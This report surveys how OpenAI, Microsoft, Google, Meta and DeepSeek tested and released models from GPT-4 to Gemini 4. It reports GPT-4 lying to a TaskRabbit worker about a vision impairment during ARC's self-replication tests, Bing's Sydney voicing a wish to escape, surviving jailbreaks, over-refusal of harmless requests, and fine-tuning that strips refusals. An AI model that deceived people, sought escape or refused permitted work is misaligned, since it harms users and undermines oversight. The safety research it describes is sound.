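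Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester who tested GPT-4, got it to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. After he connected it to scientific papers and a directory of manufacturers, it also found somewhere to have the compound made. Other testers concluded that the model could save several hours of research on weapons and would be most useful to people without scientific training, though its answers were often vague or wrong. In response, OpenAI collected extra training data on refusing requests to make dangerous chemicals.

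Testing was less extensive in languages other than English. Roya Pakzad, a human rights researcher, found more invented names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English, and stereotypes about marginalised groups even in later versions. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, was the only African tester. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that most of its testers had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that it had designed and tested its safety measures mostly in English.

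The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and gather money and computing power without human help. ARC placed the model in a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate work to copies of itself. In one exercise, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for small jobs, to help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. ARC found the model ineffective at the overall task. But ARC could not train the model further for the task and did not have the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to repeat the experiments on the final version before anyone could judge that version reliably.

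### Changing the model

OpenAI first removed some erotic text from the training data, then relied mainly on RLHF. RLHF made the model much safer, but also made it refuse harmless requests and hedge too much. To correct this, OpenAI used an early form of the rule-based rewards that Mu and colleagues later described, with GPT-4 as the grader.

The hardest requests to judge are close to the boundary between permitted and prohibited, so OpenAI had its models rewrite prohibited requests into permitted ones that were as similar as possible. For instance, a question about breaking into a neighbour's car might become one about getting into your own car after losing the key. Training on the rewritten requests taught the model not to refuse a question merely because it resembled a dangerous one. People also tried to get past the safeguards, and OpenAI trained the model on rankings of the answers they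 received.

To reduce invented facts in GPT-4, OpenAI used ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false. Public use of ChatGPT thus contributed directly to the safety work on GPT-4, as the executives had hoped in November. OpenAI also had GPT-4 produce training examples by checking its own work. The model answered a request, listed anything it had made up, rewrote the answer without those parts and checked the new version, repeating the process up to five times. Once the check found nothing more, OpenAI used the original and corrected answers as a pair to train the reward model to prefer the corrected one.

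OpenAI also worried that releasing GPT-4 could intensify a race in which companies lowered their safety standards, so it asked forecasters with strong track records how different release plans would change that risk. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the risk, as would a quieter launch than GPT-3's. OpenAI wrote in the system card that quiet launches have limited effect when people can easily try a new ability, as ChatGPT had just demonstrated. It did not explain why it rejected the longer delay.

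### The reported results

The announcement by OpenAI and the system card compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on several measures.

| Measure | GPT-4's result |
|---|---|
| Answering requests for disallowed content | 82 per cent less often than GPT-3.5 |
| Handling sensitive requests, such as medical questions, according to policy | 29 per cent more often than GPT-3.5 |
| Toxic continuations of text snippets from the web | 0.73 per cent, compared with 6.48 per cent for GPT-3.5 |
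| Internal factual tests built to mislead the model | Score 40 per cent higher than the latest GPT-3.5 |
| Avoiding invented facts about the world | 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 |
| Avoiding invented details when working from a supplied text | 29 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 |

An 82 per cent reduction means that for every 100 disallowed answers from GPT-3.5 on the test, GPT-4 gave 18. The test requests were designed to provoke bad answers, so the figure does not describe ordinary conversations. It also does not show how well the model would withstand a determined attacker, and OpenAI published examples of jailbreaks that still worked. The 40 per cent figure is also relative. A rise from 50 correct answers to 70 would count as 40 per cent, and so would a rise from 30 to 42. OpenAI shortened this on its product page to "40% more likely to produce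 factual responses", which sounds like a claim about everyday use.

OpenAI wrote the content policy, chose the questions and ran the tests, partly with its own moderation software. The published figures still give outsiders more to examine than the 2021 GPT-3 announcement, which included no figures. But they compare two different models, so they combine the effect of the safety work with the effect of a stronger starting model. Comparing GPT-4-early with GPT-4-launch would better isolate the later safety work. The system card mostly compares these two versions through pairs of sample answers, which OpenAI says it picked to illustrate particular harms.

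### Who could use GPT-4 first

On 14 March 2023, OpenAI gave ChatGPT Plus subscribers access to GPT-4, with a usage cap. Free users did not get access, although OpenAI hoped to offer them some free requests later. Programmers had to join a waiting list for the API, and OpenAI invited some of them on the first day. Researchers who studied alignment or AI's effects on society could apply for subsidised access. At first, only one partner company could use GPT-4 to read images.

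OpenAI said it imposed the cap and opened the API gradually because it expected a severe shortage of computing power. Unlike ChatGPT users at the time, API customers could write their own system instructions, which OpenAI described as the easiest way to jailbreak the model. Admitting these customers slowly therefore also had a safety advantage, because it gave the company time to notice such attacks. The system card mentions some that OpenAI detected early in the rollout.

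### The dispute over the six months

OpenAI announced that it had spent six months "iteratively aligning" GPT-4, and its product page said those months went into making the model safer and more aligned. Many people took this to mean that OpenAI had held back a finished product for half a year for safety reasons. Critics objected that a newly trained language model always needs months of further work before customers can use it, and that OpenAI might have counted this ordinary work as a safety delay.

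The length of the period partly supports the critics. About seven months passed between the end of training in August and the release in mid-March. An early version of the system card put the safety work at eight months, and a later version puts it at six. Either figure roughly covers the whole interval, which suggests that OpenAI was counting the time since training ended, not how long the safety work delayed the release.

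Much of the work also served both purposes. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that before this training, the model needed carefully designed prompts just to get it to answer questions. RLHF fixed that and also trained the model to refuse some requests. OpenAI counted accuracy and obedience to instructions among the results of the six months, and paying customers want both. GPT-4-early refused too many harmless requests, so the company had a commercial reason to keep working on refusals. If Roose's sources were right that OpenAI already planned in November to release GPT-4 in early 2023, the March release was roughly on schedule.

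Other evidence favours OpenAI. A version of GPT-4 that could follow instructions existed long before March, Roose's sources described the model as nearly ready in November, and Microsoft put a version of it into a public product in February. If OpenAI had cared only about being first, it could have released GPT-4 sooner, with weaker guardrails, instead of reviving an older model for ChatGPT. It also had little commercial need to pay specialists to test whether the model would help with nerve agents or attacks on military systems. Lauren Kahn, a security researcher who tested the model, told Murgia that its answers in her field became considerably safer over the testing period, and other security testers agreed.

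The evidence therefore supports the claim that OpenAI did several months of real safety work, but not that this work delayed GPT-4 by six months. For example, if making the model useful would have taken five months anyway, and most of the safety work happened during that time, OpenAI could truthfully describe six months of safety work even though it postponed the release by only one month. Outsiders can't measure the actual delay because OpenAI has not published when it would have released the model without the extra testing.

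The length of the safety work is also poor evidence of whether it was enough. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up* compared OpenAI's process with voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. OpenAI had followed much of the guidance by identifying risks, measuring them and trying to reduce them. But the guidance doesn't define an acceptable level of risk, so the company decided for itself when the model was safe enough. ARC called its own testing insufficient for many reasons. Aviv Ovadya, another tester, argued that developers should not only find flaws but also help threatened institutions build defences with the same model. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute wanted regulators to make companies prove before release that a system would do no harm, a standard that GPT-4 could not have met.

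The Atlantic reported that the release also frustrated OpenAI's alignment team, some of whose members feared that more advanced models could threaten human existence. Many of the outside testers were more positive. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University, for example, told Murgia that OpenAI had done well at removing openly toxic language, though he still found social biases.

OpenAI did not leave such a long interval before every later release. Before it released GPT-4o in 2024, the company realised that it would have little time for testing, a representative explained in a Sun Journal article. Staff rehearsed the tests before the model was ready and booked human evaluators in several cities. OpenAI planned to launch an earlier version that it had already tested if the results were alarming. Such preparation can shorten testing without omitting any of it, but a shorter testing period leaves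 less time to retrain a model when testers find a fault. GPT-4's testers had several rounds to report problems and check whether OpenAI had fixed them.

### Bing and Sydney

Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users in February 2023, about five weeks before GPT-4's official release. It had received the new model from OpenAI the previous summer and adapted it for search. At the time, OpenAI said only that Bing used one of its next-generation models.

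Within days, users were publishing disturbing conversations. The best known was Roose's, which ran on the front page of the *New York Times*. According to Fortune (2023), the chatbot wrote that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, and that it was in love with Roose, whose marriage it called unhappy. Microsoft had used Sydney as a code name for several years. The chatbot also insulted other users and made false statements to them.

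Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five turns, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. Because the model was hosted, the limit applied to everyone at once. The trouble had appeared mostly in long exchanges. A language model generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, so a strange reply becomes part of the input for the next one. Ending the conversation early prevents this buildup but also cuts off long, harmless discussions, and Microsoft needed months to make longer ones possible again.

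Microsoft might have seen the problem coming. It was testing the chatbot in India in November 2022, and users there complained of similar behaviour. Three months later, the chatbot reached a larger audience with much the same problems. When reporters found the complaints, Microsoft told Semafor that it had tested a chat feature based on earlier models in India since late 2020 and had used what it learned in the new Bing.

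In 2026, the Indian news outlet Madhyamam summarised a *New Yorker* investigation, which found that Microsoft's Indian trial had used GPT-4 and had bypassed a joint safety board that Microsoft and OpenAI had set up to review systems before release. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the trial. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not mention the trial at a board meeting, and board member Tasha McCauley heard about it informally afterwards. Microsoft first denied that the trial had used GPT-4, then confirmed it after the investigation appeared.

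The February launch is less well documented. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of putting the unreleased model into its search engine. But OpenAI thanks Microsoft's safety teams in the GPT-4 system card for their partnership on safe deployment, so the two companies did some joint work. It is not publicly known whether the safety board reviewed the February version or, if it did, what it concluded.

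Two companies offered versions of the same model to the public about five weeks apart, which looks like a natural experiment. Microsoft's version, Bing, produced the Sydney persona, while OpenAI's version, released after more safety work, caused no comparable episode. This is some evidence that the safety work made a difference, and that a model can be capable enough to sell before its behaviour is reliable.

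But the two products differed in more than the amount of safety work. Microsoft built on an earlier version of GPT-4 and trained it separately, and published accounts disagree about whether that training included RLHF. It also wrote its own system instructions and supplied the model with search results. Any of these differences could have contributed to Sydney's behavior. Most of the evidence about Bing comes from conversations that users published because the exchanges were strange, and nobody outside Microsoft knows how common such conversations were.

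OpenAI released ChatGPT after a two-week sprint and only modest extra checks, yet the public did not encounter behavior like Sydney's there either. ChatGPT used an older model that OpenAI had already observed in use for months, and testers had been trying earlier versions of the chatbot. Familiarity with the model and the kind of training it received may have mattered as much as the time between training and release.

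## Google from LaMDA to Gemini

Ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described a family of language models that Google had trained for conversation. Google let only small groups try LaMDA, on a few narrow tasks, until ChatGPT's success changed its plans.

### LaMDA and AI Test Kitchen

The largest LaMDA model had 137 billion parameters and was trained on 1.56 trillion words of public conversations and web pages. The researchers scored its answers separately for quality, safety and groundedness. Quality meant that an answer made sense, was specific to the conversation and was interesting. Measuring sense alone would have favoured dull answers, since a simple program that replied "I don't know" to every question and "Ok" to every statement scored 70 per cent on that measure.

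Google wrote safety objectives for LaMDA based on its published AI principles, covering harms such as dangerous suggestions and unfair bias. Crowdworkers from varied backgrounds read conversations with LaMDA and labelled the answers that broke these objectives. Google used the labels to train LaMDA to recognise unsafe answers. The model then generated several possible replies to each message, removed those it rated unsafe and sent the best remaining one. OpenAI's RLHF instead makes a model less likely to write bad answers. Google's filter needed little labelled data, but LaMDA had to write several replies for each one a user saw.

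Groundedness is the share of a chatbot's factual answers that authoritative sources support. If a chatbot gives ten answers, six of them make factual claims, and sources support three of those six, its groundedness is 50 per cent. A chatbot could raise that score by saying less, so the researchers also measured informativeness, the share of all answers that contain supported facts, which is 30 per cent here. To improve both, Google had crowdworkers check claims with a search tool and trained LaMDA to imitate them.

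Making LaMDA larger improved quality but did much less for safety and groundedness. Thoppilan and colleagues found that additional training significantly improved all three, although the model remained below human level on safety and groundedness. So by early 2022 Google had its own measurements to support caution. Those measurements also indicated a problem with invented facts, the weakness that most worried OpenAI's John Schulman before ChatGPT's launch.

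Google opened LaMDA to the public in August 2022 through an app called AI Test Kitchen. People had to sign up, and Google first admitted small groups of Android users in the US, according to ETCentric's *Google Debuts AI Test Kitchen, LaMDA Language Generator* (2022). Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot* describes the three demonstrations to which users were limited: LaMDA could describe an imagined place, break a goal into smaller tasks, or hold a conversation about dogs. The article's title refers to a Google engineer's claim that summer that LaMDA was sentient, which the company rejected. Google told users that the demonstrations were not finished products and that LaMDA had "undergone key safety improvements", as *Google Launches AI Test Kitchen for LaMDA Conversational AI* (2022) reported. In October, Google invited Australians to join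 (Chung, 2022, *Aussies, join us in the AI Test Kitchen*).

Limiting a chatbot to narrow tasks leaves less room for harm, but the developer also learns less. People planning a garden or chatting about dogs are unlikely to ask for a medical diagnosis, and Google could learn little from them about how people would use an open-ended chatbot. OpenAI learned this from ChatGPT within days, but it left the public to find the faults.

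### Why Google held back

In December 2022, after ChatGPT had passed a million users, Google employees asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed an opportunity with LaMDA. According to CNBC's account, carried by Newsio (2022), chief executive Sundar Pichai and Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, replied that Google had similar technology but that mistakes would harm it more because people have to trust its answers. Dean added that such models had known problems. Entrepreneur reported that he also said Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", but wanted to put language models into real products.

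Risks to a company's reputation and risks to the public overlap but are not the same. An invented medical fact threatens both. A chatbot that helps someone write spam may hurt other people without embarrassing its developer, while a silly mistake in front of journalists may only embarrass the developer. Google also had a commercial reason to wait, which the executives did not mention in their quoted answers. It earned most of its money from advertising, much of it next to search results, and a chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for advertisements.

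Google's attitude to these risks soon changed. In January 2023, the *New York Times* reported that, after the "code red" over ChatGPT, the company had brought its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, into meetings about its response. According to an internal presentation obtained by the newspaper, Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept in releasing AI and to create a faster route through its fairness and ethics reviews. ChatGPT's popularity had given Google more to lose by waiting, although LaMDA's test results had not suddenly improved in those weeks.

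### Bard

Pichai announced Bard, a general chatbot, on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented its new Bing. Bard ran on a smaller version of LaMDA. Pichai said this version needed much less computing power, so Google could serve more people and collect more feedback. Trusted testers would try Bard first, and Google promised to open it more widely within weeks.

The announcement contained an error. A Google advertisement showed someone asking Bard which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope would interest a nine-year-old. Bard replied that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system, but the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had done that in 2004. Reuters reported the mistake on 8 February. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell almost 8 per cent that day, reducing its market value by about $100 billion. Google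 said the error showed the importance of rigorous testing, which it was starting that week with its trusted testers.

One wrong answer shows little about how often a chatbot errs, and investors were also worried about Microsoft. Still, Google had chosen this answer for an advertisement, and anyone could have checked it with a search. The episode also bore out what Pichai and Dean had said in December, since ChatGPT invented facts too and OpenAI faced no comparable consequences.

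Staff were unhappy as well. Mollman (2023) described the February demonstration as "demoralizing" and reported that employees questioned Pichai and Bard's product lead, Jack Krawczyk, at a company meeting on 2 March. Google opened Bard to people in the US and UK on 21 March through a waiting list.

In April, Bloomberg reported more serious concerns about Bard, based on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former employees. Before the launch, one employee had called Bard a "pathological liar" in an internal discussion. Another wrote that its scuba diving advice could cause serious injury or death. Members of the team that reviewed Bard's risks concluded that it was not ready, and Bloomberg reported that their manager, Jen Gennai, overruled them.

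Google disputed this account. It told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams that apply its AI principles. Gennai said that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior managers, who decided that a limited, experimental launch was appropriate, with stronger guardrails and suitable warnings.

The two accounts disagree more about who overrode the reviewers than about whether Google went ahead despite their concerns. Bloomberg's sources may have been unusually critical, and nobody has published the full risk assessment. But Gennai's defence depends on the launch being limited and experimental, and those limits lasted about seven weeks. In May, Google ended the waiting list and opened Bard in more than 180 countries and territories.

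### Gemini Ultra

On 6 December 2023, Google announced Gemini, its next generation of models, in three sizes. Nano ran on phones, and Pro, the middle size, went into Bard the same day. Google held back Ultra, the largest, saying it was still completing extensive trust and safety checks, including red-teaming by trusted outside parties, and refining the model with more examples and RLHF. In the meantime, selected customers, developers, partners and safety experts could try Ultra.

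On 8 February 2024, 64 days after announcing Ultra, Google released it to the public in Gemini Advanced, a version of its chatbot that cost $19.99 a month. Google renamed the chatbot from Bard to Gemini the same day.

As with GPT-4, it is unclear how much of this delay was for safety, because RLHF again served both safety and usefulness. Shortly before the announcement, The Information reported that Google had postponed public events for Gemini because the model did not reliably handle some non-English requests, which is at least as much a quality problem as a safety problem. Google had also published scores showing Ultra ahead of the best earlier results on 30 of 32 standard tests, so it received credit for the model two months before ordinary customers could check its abilities. On the other hand, Google treated its models differently according to their abilities and released the weaker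 Pro model first. A developer that cared only about publicity could have opened Ultra to a few paying customers in December.

The checks on Ultra did not cover every part of the product well enough. Two weeks after the launch, Google stopped its chatbot from generating pictures of people because it had produced historically inaccurate ones, such as Black and Asian soldiers in German Second World War uniforms. The pictures came from a separate model, Imagen 2. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The feature had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests.

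### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Testing before a release reassures outsiders only if they can see the results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, its equivalent of OpenAI's system card. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had agreed to the White House's voluntary commitments of 2023, under which reports on new models should cover safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing. Later that year, Google agreed to a G7 code of conduct that called for public reports on advanced systems.

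Google's defence depended on what counts as a release. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model was "experimental". She said that Google used such releases to gather feedback from a limited launch before the finished version, and that it had already done safety testing and red-teaming. But within days, Google gave the experimental model to free users of its chatbot. If a company can call a model experimental while anyone with an account can use it, a promise to report on releases no longer protects the model's first users.

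Google published a short model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in mid-April. Kevin Bankston of the non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology criticised it as meagre. Fortune reported his suggestion that Google either had not finished its safety tests before releasing its most powerful model or had a new policy of withholding results until a model reached all its users. By then Google was calling the model a "preview" but also offering it widely to American college students. A spokesperson said that a fuller safety report would come "once per model family". Bankston worried that Google might therefore stop reporting separately on each model.

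Neither explanation has been publicly confirmed. If the tests were unfinished, users faced unknown risks, whereas if they were finished but unpublished, Google knew the risks and outsiders didn't. The dispute continued into August, when 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking commitments it had made at an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, told *Time* that it was keeping those commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5.

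### Extra time for Deep Think

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described an updated Frontier Safety Framework, its internal rule for dangerous abilities. The framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. When a model reaches a relevant level, Google reviews a safety case before any external launch. A safety case is a detailed argument that the company has reduced the risks to a manageable level, and Google itself judges what is manageable. Google also extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research.

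Google documented Gemini 3 Pro more promptly. It released the model on 18 November 2025 and published the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) the same month. The framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, automated AI research and harmful manipulation, and includes an exploratory approach to models that act against their developers' intentions.

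When Google released Gemini 3, it held back Deep Think, a mode in which the model spends longer on a problem and explores several ideas in parallel. The company said in its launch announcement that it was taking extra time for safety evaluations and comments from safety testers. Subscribers to Google AI Ultra, its most expensive consumer plan, received the mode on 4 December, 16 days after the main release. Google had given almost the same reason that May for holding back the Gemini 2.5 version of Deep Think.

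A mode that reasons for longer can make a model more capable even when the model's name stays the same, so it makes sense to test that mode separately. Longer reasoning also uses more computing power, which gave Google another reason to start with its highest-paying customers, though paying more for a subscription is not evidence that a user is trustworthy.

### Gemini 4 goes to defenders first

In 2026 Google began to give security teams access to its strongest models before it gave access to users of its chatbot. In July it limited Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and fixing software flaws, to governments and trusted partners. Popa and Flynn (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*, warned that AI agents were becoming able to find flaws faster than defenders could fix them. Such a model could help a hospital fix a flaw in its software or help a thief exploit it, so it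 matters who gets the model first.

Google manages this early access through its Fairwind Program, a form of trusted access. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* presents the programme as a way for government agencies, cloud customers and security firms to deal with weaknesses before attackers use them. It has more than 650 partners, according to the German site KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), and applicants go through a background check. Under the conditions in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, only an organisation's internal security, incident-response or penetration-testing teams may use the models. Each person needs an individual phishing-resistant login, and the organisation must track what its employees do. Partners may simulate attacks or take malicious software apart, but only for defence or academic research.

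On 30 September Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its first new top model after what Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, called a long gap, and released it to a small group of these defenders. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such abilities safely "requires a phased approach" (*Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, Hürriyet Daily News). Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, gave more of the company's reasons: it was still adjusting the guardrails with feedback from early testers, taking part in a voluntary US government process for pre-release access to models, and strengthening safeguards against cyberattacks and against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse.

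The defenders received a version of Argon without its cybersecurity guardrails, so they could show Google what the model was able to do, but not whether the guardrails would stop an attacker or hinder an ordinary programmer. Google needed red teams and other early users to find that out. Google DeepMind quotes firms in law, finance and medicine that had tried Gemini 4, but their published comments praise its abilities and do not discuss its refusals.

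Argon became more widely available on 13 October. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers under the heading "now available for everyone". According to Google DeepMind's product page, consumer access is for subscribers to its Pro and Ultra plans. On the same day, Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described the company's approach to safety.

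Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), also from October, runs to more than 90 pages and is far more extensive than the documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It covers training, safeguards during use, monitoring of accounts after launch and resistance to jailbreaks, with separate sections on independent tests of chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and manipulation. Google was still judging its own model, but the report gave outsiders specific findings to question. For example, Google found that Argon does not significantly speed up AI research from end to end, although some parts are becoming automated.

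Google announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 28 October, 15 days after Argon's wider release. Google again gave access first to selected cyber defenders. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* that Google would gather feedback and refine its safeguards before opening the model to others. Google gave no date for the wider release, saying only that it would come as soon as possible.

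Google had reason to be cautious, because Carbon scored 54.8 per cent on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can work out how to exploit a software flaw. Argon scored 42.0. Google ran Carbon's cybersecurity tests without guardrails, so the score shows what a person could do with an unrestricted model, rather than what a subscriber can do. On reliability, Carbon made about half as many unsupported claims as Argon, and in coding work by Google's own teams, alerts about serious behaviour that conflicted with instructions fell by almost 80 per cent. Carbon also resisted every attack in an outside test of malicious instructions hidden in documents, where Argon had failed 0.7 per cent of the time.

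The same announcement also showed Google competing with other developers. Carbon ranked first on a widely used index of model abilities, one point ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, when almost nobody could use it. *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Kavukcuoglu as writing that the model illustrated "the pace at which we're pushing the frontier forward". As with Gemini Ultra, Google could advertise its lead while holding the model back.

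Google released Gemini 4 Carbon to Ultra subscribers, paying developers and businesses on 10 November. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* that the Ultra plan started at $100 a month in the US. In Google's search engine, only subscribers aged 18 or over could use the model, with daily limits.

| Model | Announced | First open to consumers | Days between | Who had access in between |
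|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 6 February 2023 | 21 March 2023, free with a waiting list | 43 | Trusted testers |
| Gemini Ultra | 6 December 2023 | 8 February 2024, paid | 64 | Selected customers, developers, partners and safety experts |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 18 November 2025 | 4 December 2025, paid | 16 | Safety testers |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026, paid | 13 | Vetted cyber defenders and other early testers |
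| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026 | 10 November 2026, paid | 13 | Selected cyber defenders |

These intervals measure the head start that outside testers and defenders had over the public. They do not measure how long Google tested each model, because testing starts before an announcement and Google chooses when to announce. Argon and Carbon had the same interval, although Carbon was better at exploiting flaws. This may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if Google had planned a two-week stage in advance instead of waiting for a particular result. A security team can scan its most important systems with a new model in thirteen days, but many organisations need longer to fix the flaws it finds, and their suppliers must often write the fix first.

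## Llama, DeepSeek and gpt-oss, released as open weights

Google kept Gemini 4 Argon's weights on servers it controlled, so it could give cyber defenders access to the model 13 days before its subscribers. A developer gives up that control when it publishes a model's weights, as Meta, DeepSeek and, in 2025, OpenAI did.

### The case for open weights

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the business case for open weights in an open letter in July 2024, when Meta published Llama 3.1. He argued that companies want to train a model on their own data without sending that data to a supplier, and don't want to depend on a supplier who can change the model or its price. He said that running the largest Llama 3.1 model on one's own servers costs about half as much as using a hosted model such as GPT-4o. He also said Meta could afford to release the weights because it does not make its money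 by selling access to models.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes some of the same advantages, including that people can run an open model privately and rely on a version that no provider can alter or retire. A hospital that has spent months checking a model against its own records can keep using exactly that model. Researchers with the weights can also record the numbers a model computes partway through an answer, change some of them and see how the answer changes, while a chatbot's user sees only text. Some of AISI's safety research needs this access. Basdevant and colleagues add that regulators and independent auditors need such tools to assess large systems.

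Other advocates care most about who controls the technology. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Its licence leaves the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, gave a more competitive reason in a 2024 interview, saying that secrecy gives only a temporary lead and that his company's lasting advantage was what its staff had learned.

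In 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, was investigating a break-in that involved OpenAI's models, but the guardrails on leading US hosted models blocked its requests for help. It instead used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, calls this overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

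Publishing a model's weights doesn't make it usable by everyone. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27 per cent named the cost of computing as an obstacle to using open models, and 23 per cent named the difficulty of running them. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* makes the same point about poorer countries, where data, hardware and expertise are scarce regardless of the licence. "Open" also usually refers only to the weights. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases, and none included a full account of the training data.

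### LLaMA leaks in a week

Meta began with a restricted release of LLaMA, a family of four models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters, which it announced on 24 February 2023. It published the technical paper but gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, at universities, public bodies, civil-society groups and company laboratories. The licence banned commercial use.

On 3 March 2023 someone posted a link to the weights of Meta's LLaMA on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through file-sharing networks. Meta asked websites to take copies down and defended its release policy as a balance between responsibility and openness.

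Programmers soon had the smallest version of LLaMA running on ordinary laptops. On 13 March researchers at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that follows instructions. They had spent less than $600 training it, using 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. They closed their public demonstration of Alpaca after about a week because of its cost and its false answers, but nobody could withdraw the leaked copies of LLaMA.

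Two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Zuckerberg in June to criticise the release and ask how Meta had assessed the risks. Meta nevertheless released Llama 2 more openly in July 2023, letting almost anyone download it and use it commercially, and included a chat version trained with RLHF. Only companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users needed permission. No major disaster has been publicly traced to the LLaMA leak, but this is weak evidence that the leak was harmless, because nobody could monitor how people used the copies.

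### DeepSeek R1 as chatbot and download

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. DeepSeek hosted R1 in its own chatbot and through an API, and also published the weights under a licence that allows almost any use. A week later its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17 per cent in a day as investors wondered whether AI would need fewer chips than they had assumed. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by a research group that tracks AI progress, R1's cost is a thirtieth that of o1, OpenAI's comparable model.

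DeepSeek released R1 both as a hosted chatbot and as open weights, so the two channels can be compared. At the end of January, the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database containing users' chat histories open to the internet. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. Neither problem affected people who ran the weights on their own machines, and Microsoft was already offering R1 from its own servers.

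The guardrails also differed. DeepSeek's researchers later reported in *Nature* that R1 alone was about as safe as GPT-4o, and considerably safer with the company's separate system for screening conversations. Only DeepSeek's own service had that system on by default.

Further training can also remove a model's learned refusals. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity published a version of R1 retrained to discuss subjects censored in China, such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Many people would welcome that change, but a developer cannot allow it while preventing others from removing refusals about weapons.

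It is less clear how much people used R1 for serious work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody did anything economically valuable with it, and contrasts it with the open models of summer 2026, which can do many of the coding jobs that Anthropic built its business on. The claim about R1 is surely too sweeping, but R1 did get more attention than its usefulness justified.

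### OpenAI tests the worst case

OpenAI planned to release an open-weight language model in summer 2025, its first since GPT-2. On 11 July, with the launch due the following week, Altman postponed it for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. He explained that nobody can pull weights back once they are out. OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August in two sizes, the smaller of which could run on a good laptop.

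Ordinary red-teaming would have revealed little about the risks of gpt-oss, because an attacker with the weights doesn't need a jailbreak. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* had already suggested that developers hold open models to a higher standard than hosted ones, since they can fix so little after release, and that they test a model by deliberately training it to misbehave. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this. OpenAI trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing, then used its own training methods and computing power to try to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Outside experts reviewed the plan.

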